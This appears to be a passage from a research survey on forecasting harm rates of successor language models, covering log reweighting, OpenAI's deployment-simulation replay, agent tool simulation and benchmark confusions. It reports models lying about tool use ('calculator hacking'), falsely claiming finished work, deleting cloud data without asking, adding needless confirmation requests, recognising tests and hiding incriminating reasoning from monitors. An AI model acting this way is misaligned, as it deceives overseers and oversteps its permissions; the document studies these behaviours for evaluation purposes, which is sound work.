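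Newer methods avoid the weights. *OTROPE* proposes a method that doesn't need the probabilities of replies, which it argues make the weights highly unstable for long texts. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) covers models that take many steps in an environment. It trains a simulator on logged episodes and runs the new model inside it. This may be useful when real actions are expensive or dangerous, but the simulator has learned only from what earlier models did, so its predictions are guesses when the successor does something new.

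### Where old replies can still be useful

Landesberg and Narayan say reweighting may work for near-identical models, short outputs and choices between tools. When there are few possible outputs, the log can contain many examples of each. Suppose a model answers only "allow" or "block", and fine-tuning raises the share of dangerous requests it allows from 5% to 10%. Each wrong "allow" in the log then has a weight of 2, and 1,000 logged answers give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a new run of the same size.

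Reweighting makes most sense when the log records something the developer can't easily obtain again, such as how real users reacted. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses it to compare rules for choosing a health coach's tool and conversational style at each turn. The weights stay manageable because they depend on these choices rather than on the wording of whole replies. The study capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. But the pilot log had only 23 sessions, and the study doesn't claim that its estimates of a rule's long-run effects are unbiased.

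A cap like this can make the estimate too low when harm is rare, because the few weights it reduces may be those of the harmful responses. In the worked example, capping the weight of 200 at 50 would lower the average estimate from 20% to 5%.

Bhargava and colleagues limit the range of possible replies in another way, by treating a model as if it chose from a short list of its most frequent responses to each query. One of their simulations used seven possible responses. A short list may be reasonable for estimating which answers people prefer, but it would leave out a harmful reply that the predecessor gives once in a thousand times.

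### Choosing the best of several replies

Old replies are also useful when the successor is the predecessor with a selection step added. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes $N$ replies to a prompt, a separate scoring model rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. The original model could have written any reply the system shows, so the condition for reweighting holds.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that the weight depends only on the reply's rank. Let $F$ be the probability that another reply from the same model scores no higher. If no two replies have the same score, the weight is

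$$w=N F^{N-1}.$$

The reply has $N$ chances to be among the candidates, and it is selected if the other $N-1$ all score lower. With four candidates, a reply with the highest possible score has a weight of 4, and one with the median score has a weight of 0.5. The developer can estimate $F$, the fraction of the original model's replies that score lower, by sampling more replies from that model and scoring them, without knowing the probability of any full reply.

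No weight can exceed $N$, so best-of-$N$ sampling can raise the harm rate by at most a factor of $N$. If the predecessor's harm rate is 1.2%, its rate with best-of-8 can't exceed 8 × 1.2% = 9.6%, however the scoring model ranks the replies, because a harmful reply can be selected only if at least one of the eight candidates is harmful.

As $N$ grows, though, the selected replies become rarer in the log. If the scores are distinct, the formula gives an effective sample size of about $2n/N$ for large $N$. Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems, using three small models and two scoring models. They stored 512 replies to each of 3,973 problems but revealed whether the answer was correct for only one reply to each. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 at $N=1$ to about 25 at $N=256$ and 10 at $N=512$.

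The estimates became correspondingly less precise. At $N=256$, the 95% intervals from weighting alone were 0.62 to 0.74 wide on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Adding predictions of which replies were correct reduced the widths to between 0.13 and 0.36, but the intervals then contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the models. The method is therefore more useful for a choice among 4 or 8 replies than among hundreds. These results are also for accuracy, and estimating a low harm rate would require a much larger log.

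A developer who has stored many replies per prompt may not need weights. It can apply the selection rule to groups of $N$ stored replies and have the judge label the selected ones. This tests the new system itself, because the replies come from the model inside it, and it requires only new labels.

### The successor's probability of a stored reply

Teacher forcing has another use, which is easy to mistake for scoring a log. A developer can take a harmful reply from the log and compute how probable it is under the successor:

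$$\ln M(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln M(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the reply's $T$ tokens. This does run the successor, and the result changes if fine-tuning has changed the model. But it describes one exact wording, whereas the harm rate is the total probability of all harmful replies. A reply of 200 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about $10^{-44}$, so its absolute value is of little use.

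Changes in this probability can also be misleading. Suppose the predecessor occasionally gave dangerous instructions in paragraphs, and fine-tuning on technical manuals has taught the successor to write numbered lists. The stored paragraphs may then be less probable under the successor, even if it gives the same instructions more often.

An average over tokens can also hide a change in how likely the successor is to comply. Suppose a harmful reply of 200 tokens begins with "Sure", and the successor's probability of that word rises from 0.001 to 0.20 while the probabilities of all later tokens stay the same. The successor is now 200 times as likely to give this reply, but the average log-probability per token has risen by only 0.026 nats. The probabilities of the other 199 tokens measure how likely the successor is to continue a harmful reply that has already been started for it.

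These objections do not apply when the possible answers form a short, fixed list. If the only answers are "allow" and "block", for example, their probabilities add up to 1, and the developer can read off the chance of a harmful answer to each prompt without any sampling error. For open-ended replies, stored answers can help the developer decide which prompts to run first. If a stored harmful reply is much more probable under the successor than under the earlier model, the developer should send that prompt to the successor many times and have the judge label the new replies.

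## Replaying stored conversations with a new final reply

A log of real conversations can also supply prompts. The developer cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the successor write a new reply in place of the predecessor's. The judge labels only that new reply. The retained part of the conversation, called the *stored prefix*, may include earlier replies from the predecessor.

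Replay starts from the same file as a rescored log, but it belongs with fixed prompt sets because the successor writes the reply that the judge reads. Unlike ordinary prompts, though, these contain the predecessor's words. Write $D_{M_0}$ for the distribution of prefixes from conversations with the predecessor $M_0$, and $D_M$ for the distribution from conversations that people will have with the successor $M$. Scoring the log, replaying it and releasing the successor then give three different harm rates:

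$$\underbrace{H_j(M_0,D_{M_0})}_{\text{log}}\qquad\underbrace{H_j(M,D_{M_0})}_{\text{replay}}\qquad\underbrace{H_j(M,D_M)}_{\text{actual use}}$$

Replay tests the successor's own replies, but in conversations that users had with its predecessor. Suppose a user asked the predecessor how to read a partner's private messages, got a refusal, and asked again with a more sympathetic reason. This conversation supplies two prefixes. The first is the opening request alone, and replay will show whether the successor complies with it. The second also includes the refusal and the second request, which would never occur if the successor complied at once. The user would instead ask follow-up questions, perhaps about how to avoid being noticed, and the log has none of those. Input coverage therefore has to extend to whole conversations, including the earlier replies that users will have seen.

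### OpenAI's test on its own traffic

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
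3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of new replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real replies and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Enterprise accounts, the API and the coding agent Codex, so its rates describe only part of what OpenAI's models do.

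In the main test, GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2, and Williams and colleagues forecast how often it would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as misreporting a tool's output. GPT-5 Thinking judged the responses in every category, and for the misalignment categories it also read the model's reasoning.

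Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered a second set, which the main results use. Nobody on the team looked at the measured outcomes until the next day, so the second set was blind to them, but it came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding on the release. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

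The search in step 3 has succeeded once, also in retrospect. GPT-5.1 introduced *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. Rescoring GPT-5's replies could not have caught it, because the behaviour appeared only with the next model. This is a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many others such an audit would find.

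### Copying the old rates or running the new model

Williams and colleagues also compared replay with the best forecast a response log can provide. Their *previous-rate baseline* predicts that the successor will have the same rate in each category as was measured for the deployed model. Anyone who scores the predecessor's replies and presents the result as the successor's harm rate is making this forecast, perhaps without realising it. The baseline had excellent data, with about 200,000 recent GPT-5.2 conversations labelled for the same 20 categories.

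Replay came closer to GPT-5.4's measured rate in 11 of the 20 categories. Here are six of the 20, three where replay was closer and three where it was farther off, with rates in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured (the baseline's forecast) | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
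| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered test compared average scores over all categories, and replay did slightly worse than the copying baseline. The score, a negative log-likelihood, measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. To test the average difference, Williams and colleagues tried every combination of signs for the 20 score differences. About 66% of the combinations favoured replay at least as strongly as the observed one did (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that replay forecasts better than copying. An earlier version had shown a better result for replay, with 12 wins and p = 0.20, but it used an incorrect GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7.

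A few common behaviours dominate that average because the penalty for the same proportional error grows with the rate. Forecasting half the true rate is penalised a hundred times as much when the rate is 300 as when it is 3. Fabricated facts added more to replay's penalty than any other category, and without that category replay would have had the better average. However, replay's success on lying about tools kept it from losing by much more.

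Replay did better in categories where the real rate changed more between the two models. It won 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to many of GPT-5.4's rates being close to GPT-5.2's, and to a fixed bias in the simulation that matters most when little else has changed.

The pattern also has a simpler explanation. The baseline, which copies the old rate, has an error exactly as large as the change, so replay is more accurate whenever its own error is smaller than the change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. If replay were off by that much in every category, it would beat the baseline only in those that changed by more than that. Looking only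 at large changes therefore selects categories where the baseline did badly, which makes replay look somewhat better than it is.

A developer still can't choose between the methods on this basis, because the size of the change is unknown until someone runs the successor. No one could have predicted from GPT-5.2's log that lying about tools would triple while concealed uncertainty stayed at about 245 per 100,000. Past releases help a little. The rate of self-harm content had barely changed from one model to the next, while the rate of hate content had more than tripled with GPT-5.1 and then halved with GPT-5.2. A developer might therefore have guessed that the hate rate would change again, but not that it would double rather than halve.

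The previous-rate baseline always forecasts no change, so it can never predict that a successor will be worse, which is the kind of case that matters for safety. Williams and colleagues found that, across all tracked categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold. Replay did worse than the baseline on stable categories, where a developer would have had a somewhat inaccurate figure for a rate that had hardly changed. That seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of being warned about larger changes.

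### Representative conversations or difficult ones

OpenAI's usual safety test, Challenging Prompts, also runs the new model on real conversations, chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. It therefore has the weaknesses of any set selected by past failure. Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts on disallowed content over three releases. For changes of at least 1.5 times, replay gave the correct direction in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

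Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of its extremism prompts, so the test showed no change each time, and the comparison counts a tie as a miss. These misses are partly due to the harsh scoring rule, but they also show a real weakness, since the rate in actual use changed by a factor of at least 2.5 at every release. Replay's one miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a decrease but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

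For GPT-5.4, the study also tested how accurate the forecast rates were. Challenging Prompts gives failure rates on hard cases, so Williams and colleagues converted them to rates in ordinary use by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. Replay scored better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But they found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not be called confirmatory. Before the correction, replay scored better in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006).

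Using real conversations also helps because they don't look like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts in a fresh context and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. It often recognised the tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file with a particular name. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in 26.8% of tests for scheming.

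### Where the errors came from

The forecasts could go wrong because people talked to GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, or because the simulation reproduced ChatGPT poorly. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release.

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own | the prefixes | error from old conversations |
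| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations and GPT-5.4 in real use | the environment | error from the simulation |

With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is direct and fairly reassuring evidence that the replies from the predecessor, GPT-5.2, in the prefixes, together with any change in what users asked, added only limited error. But both models served the same product within a few months of each other. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result after a large jump in capability, and a model fine-tuned for a new job may be used in quite different conversations.

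Most of the large errors came from the simulation. The worst was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 incidents per 100,000 but occurred at 35.2 in real use, a 21-fold underestimate. A developer relying on that forecast would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

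Old traffic can be a problem even when the model stays the same. In many categories, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between models, though OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

### Comparing one simulation with another

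A developer can check the simulation before release by having the predecessor generate new final replies to its own stored conversations and comparing them with the replies it gave in the live service.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and some of the latter errors were too large to be noise. To forecast changes, OpenAI then compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, with a simulation of GPT-5.5. Any bias that affects both equally drops out. A developer who wants a rate can multiply the predecessor's measured rate by the ratio of the two simulated ones:

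$$\hat H=H_{\text{measured}}(M_0)\times\frac{H_{\text{simulated}}(M)}{H_{\text{simulated}}(M_0)}.$$

This formula would have improved the harassment forecast in the GPT-5.4 study. The simulated rates were far too low for both models. Simulation gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, whose measured rate was 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, whose true rate was 63.4. The formula gives 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer. For sexual content, it gives 81.4, which is further from the true 110.2 than the direct forecast of 92.1, so the simulation's bias isn't always the same for both models.

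For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed mental-health replies would fall about 40%. It also forecast that concealed uncertainty would fall 10% and false claims of finished work would fall about 30%. These were the changes that passed a significance test at the 10% level, without correction for testing many categories. If there were about 20 categories, as in the earlier study, chance alone could produce up to two such results.

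OpenAI did not check its previous forecasts, for GPT-5.5, against what happened, because it had since changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promises to do better in future. Improving the method is reasonable, but replay loses one of its main advantages when nobody can score the forecast. A developer can avoid this by archiving the prefixes and the simulation software with the forecast.

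### When the model uses tools

Replay is harder when the successor acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. The developer can't always restore these to their earlier state. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex running GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. To make its answers realistic, the simulating model could consult:

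- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only versions of network services

They then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real run and a simulated one with the same beginning, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when it had all of it. However, they had tuned the simulator's instructions against this kind of judge over eight rounds, and a simulation can look real but differ in how often it provokes rare misbehaviour. There is better evidence for the simulation in GPT-5.4's replays of its own tasks, where it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones.

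Output coverage is also a problem for recorded tool results. They are a fixed log of the environment's replies, so they help only while the successor does roughly what the predecessor did. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. A new kind of misbehaviour also seems most likely in those cases.

OpenAI has since used the method on two more models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated run passed as the real one 42% of the time. OpenAI forecast that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. It saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use, which supports the forecast, though it describes the absolute rates as low. Many of the findings about Sol's misbehaviour came from replay, according to Transformer's news report on the release, *GPT-5.6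 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra is also less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and OpenAI's judge for Sol's coding tasks relied on the model's reasoning. If the judge for Astra did too, it may have missed more misbehaviour, which could explain some of the fall in flags. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, so the improvement may well be real, though the factor of two is less certain.

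### What happens after the new reply

Deployment Simulation stops after one new reply. The user's next message in the log answers the predecessor's reply, not the new one, so continuing the conversation would require a simulated user. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

That finding concerns average rates in ordinary traffic, and some harms may build up only over a long exchange. OpenAI tests for these harms separately with adversarial simulated users, whose messages respond to what the model has just said. On OpenAI's fixed set of difficult conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies was 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With simulated users, it was 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for Sol. A test that ends after one reply cannot show whether Sol's advantage lasts in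 longer conversations. These results are only weak evidence that it disappears, because the differences are small and OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for them.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, but WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, might be a substitute. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their chats, so any earlier replies in these prefixes come from much older models. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of the conversations.

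Estimates from WildChat prefixes differed from the rates in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for prefixes from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

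In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report a similar test that adds two older models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared with WildChat data at about the rate seen in real use. However, 95% of the forecasts were accurate only to within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with agents as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so the collection has little resembling a long task with tools.

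Public prefixes also allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of them to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking look for anything misaligned in the replies. Anthropic researchers had also ranked 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates artificial high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll say this may only mean that both methods measure general quality. They also warn that the judge may favour OpenAI's own models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

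### Harms too rare for the sample

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The failure may be rare because few prefixes provoke it, or because the successor seldom gives the harmful reply to a common prefix.

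Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) present a method for the second case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make an unsafe version of the model under test by *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They then sample replies from this unsafe version instead of from a predecessor, have a judge label them, and apply importance weights.

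This is the same reweighting that works badly on a predecessor's log, but here the sampled model does harm more often than the one being measured. Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so once in five. In 500 replies from the real model, the developer would probably see no harmful ones. In 500 from the unsafe version, there would be about 100 harmful replies, each with a weight of about 0.0005, compared with 200 in the earlier example. If those weights were all equal, the standard error would be about 9% of the harm rate.

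In practice, the weights vary, especially over long replies. Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by letting the unsafe version write only the opening of a reply before the real model takes over. From that point both versions give the same probabilities, which cancel, so only the opening affects the weight. They also mix the two models' word probabilities so that the unsafe version can produce anything the real one can. They choose the strength of the steering, the switching point and the mixture automatically, using a tenth of the prompts.

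To check the results, they drew 10,000 ordinary replies to each of 313 harmful requests from five open models and counted the harmful ones. The new estimates generally agreed with these counts while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, but over 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

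Rewording a request can matter even more than asking again. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain, non-adversarial paraphrases of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Ten thousand samples can't confirm so small a figure as the first, but direct sampling did confirm that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful replies quickly. A precise estimate for one stored prefix may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when someone asks for the same thing in other words.

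Estimates for many prompts can be combined into a forecast for new ones. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose chance of a harmful reply is at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If 99.9% of prompts are below the threshold, for example, a thousand new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. Angell and colleagues fitted such forecasts to 30% of their paraphrases, and the forecasts predicted the other 70% well. They seem to have split the paraphrases individually, so most of the "new" prompts were probably rewordings of requests already in the fitted set. Prompts on unfamiliar subjects would be a harder test.

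The method needs access to the model's weights, which most outsiders don't have. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering, so its use on long stored conversations is still a proposal. The method also can't find a failure that no stored prefix triggers. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which would help with rare prefixes that the log contains. Neither approach would help if the danger comes from something users could not do with the predecessor.

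## How reports on fine-tuned models confuse the two, and how to check

People outside the company that built a model rarely see the log behind its safety score. They see the model's name, a benchmark's name and a percentage, and these can look the same whether the model wrote the replies, judged them or had no part in the test. Published papers and software documentation show how at least four kinds of mix-up between these cases could happen, but not how often they do.

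### One name for prompts and for replies

HarmBench is best known as a list of harmful requests, which is how Mitra used it on the Gemma models, but researchers also use the name for a set of stored replies. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, used both kinds to test a classifier that labels harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. They call the 239 prompts HarmBenchPrompt and the 602 prompts with stored replies HarmBenchResponse. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, also tested a classifier on both kinds, but they call each one HarmBench. Their headings show which is which, but anyone who copies a number into a summary can easily omit the heading.

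A low score can be good on one kind of test and bad on another. Rao and colleagues measure classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 9.6% on the HarmBench prompts, which is very poor. A chat model with a harm rate of 9.6% on the same prompts would have answered about nine in ten harmlessly.

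BeaverTails can cause the same confusion. It contains prompts with replies by Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model fine-tuned from Meta's first Llama, but researchers also run its prompts on new models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took 1,200 of their 1,840 safety prompts from BeaverTails. Of these, 700 came from a list meant for testing models, and 500 from a test set of about 30,000 prompts with stored replies. The researchers kept only the prompts and had each fine-tuned model answer them. If they had given the same judge the stored replies instead, they would have measured Alpaca-7B each time.

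| Collection | What it stores | Who wrote the replies | What a score on it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, as prompts | harmful requests | no replies stored | the model that answers them, or a classifier that labels the requests |
| HarmBench, as replies | 602 prompts with replies | earlier models | a judge |
| BeaverTails | prompts with replies | Alpaca-7B | a judge |
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 unsafe prompts | no replies stored | the model that answers them |
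| XSTest | 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts | no replies stored | the model that answers them |
| XSTest-Resp | about 450 prompts with replies | eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B | a judge |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts with replies | the same eight models | a judge |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 unsafe prompts | no replies stored | the model that answers them |

Some of these logs can't even be used to measure the models that wrote the replies. Rao and colleagues got the replies in WildGuardTest by adding an instruction to each prompt that told the model to refuse or comply. The share of harmful replies therefore depends mostly on how many prompts carried each instruction. This is a sensible way to collect varied examples for testing a judge, but it doesn't show how often any of the eight models would give harmful replies in ordinary use.

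An evaluation that uses a prompt-only dataset may not have run a chat model. For example, Rao and colleagues test a classifier on the HarmBench prompts, and it labels the requests themselves without any answers being generated.

### A judge's accuracy read as a model's safety

Many judges are fine-tuned language models, so "a fine-tuned model's results on safety benchmarks" may be a judge's results. WildGuard is a version of Mistral 7B that Rao and colleagues trained to label text. In *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to score how well replies follow a written policy, such as one on what is suitable for children under 13. They report that it performs strongly on public safety benchmarks and on a new test of human-labelled prompts and replies. A developer looking for a small chat model for children could misread these results as evidence that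 the model's own replies are safe, although the paper clearly calls it a moderation filter.

The mistake is easier to make with a general-purpose model that can both judge and chat. In Rao and colleagues' results, GPT-4 has an F1 of 100% on the HarmBench prompts. This score shows that it recognised every prompt as harmful, not that it would have refused them. A model can have one ability without the other, and *DataShield* suggests that this happens after fine-tuning.

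Stored replies are the right test when the successor is a judge. A judge takes prompts with replies as input, so a fixed response log serves as its fixed prompt set, and running the new judge on the log produces new verdicts. The F1 scores on the HarmBench replies, 52.0% for Llama Guard and 77.8% for its successor, Llama Guard 2, are therefore a fair comparison of the two judges.

Even when F1 is used to evaluate a judge, it depends on the proportion of harmful replies in the log. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 94% on a log with equal numbers of each, but 62% on a log where 1% of replies are harmful, because more than half of its flags are then false alarms. A high F1 on a balanced public collection is therefore weak evidence that the judge will measure harm rates reliably when harm is rare.

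Rao and colleagues also ran a true test of a chat model and its successor. They sent 2,000 harmful prompts, disguised to get around safety training, to the open 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and to a version of it fine-tuned for safety. GPT-4 judged whether each model had complied.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no filter | Attacks that succeeded, with WildGuard as a filter |
|---|---|---|
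| Tulu 2 | 79.8% | 2.4% |
| Tulu 2, fine-tuned for safety | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Fine-tuning changed the result greatly because the models wrote new replies. WildGuard's F1 on stored replies would have been the same with either version of Tulu 2. The fine-tuned version's rate is low partly because its training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. The 2.4% is for Tulu 2 and the filter together, so anyone who uses the model without the filter should expect a rate closer to 79.8% on such prompts.

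None of these papers confuses a judge with the model it judges, and each makes clear what the researchers tested.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | Replies in the test | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | versions of Llama and Qwen | newly generated | the fine-tuned chat models |
| Rao and colleagues, Tulu 2 | Tulu 2, fine-tuned for safety | newly generated | the fine-tuned chat model |
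| Rao and colleagues, WildGuard | WildGuard | stored, or none | a judge |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | GLiGuard | stored, or none | a judge |
| Fatehkia and colleagues | PAM | stored | a judge |

### Results carried over from the base model

The publisher of a fine-tuned model may repeat the base model's safety results. This is accurate if the results appear under the base model's name, but listing them under the new model's name amounts to a forecast that they haven't changed, like the previous-rate baseline in OpenAI's replay study.

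For Tulu 2, that forecast would have been 79.8% when the measured rate was 2.3%, making the successor look much worse than it was. For Qwen3 4B, going by the judge's verdicts in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the forecast would have been too high after training on school mathematics but too low after training on multiple-choice science. A developer who hadn't run the fine-tuned models could not have known which error to expect.

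Carried-over results are hard to spot because people use one name for many versions of a model. A result for "Qwen3 4B" might belong to the original release, a checkpoint fine-tuned on science questions, or the same checkpoint with a filter in front of it. A reader needs the name of the exact checkpoint, not just the model family.

### What the EU code lets a developer reuse

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a developer to rely on the assessment of an earlier model under some conditions. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). The relevant rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models and concentrates on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The experts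 who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, so most people who fine-tune models are outside the chapter's scope.

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code must carry out a full risk assessment, but it need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It may also treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment, with its report sent to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other good reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

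1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. On light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk, the model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

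The second condition requires the developer to run the benchmarks on the fine-tuned model, but these measure what a model can do, not how often it does harm. A model could still meet this condition if fine-tuning left its knowledge of biology unchanged but weakened its refusals. The third condition should exclude such a model, but a developer who hasn't rerun any safety prompts may not know that the refusals have weakened.

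A good reply to this objection is that even harmless fine-tuning data can make a model more willing to comply with dangerous requests, as published studies have shown. A developer aware of these studies arguably has reasonable grounds to suspect an increase in risk. On this reading, the developer would have to rerun at least a fixed prompt set before relying on the third condition. But the conditions don't state this explicitly, and a developer could read them more leniently.

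A developer whose model qualifies for a particular risk doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of that risk. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the provision on safer models as one of the clauses that keep the code focused on the frontier. That aim is reasonable because a full external evaluation of every minor version would use up scarce expertise.

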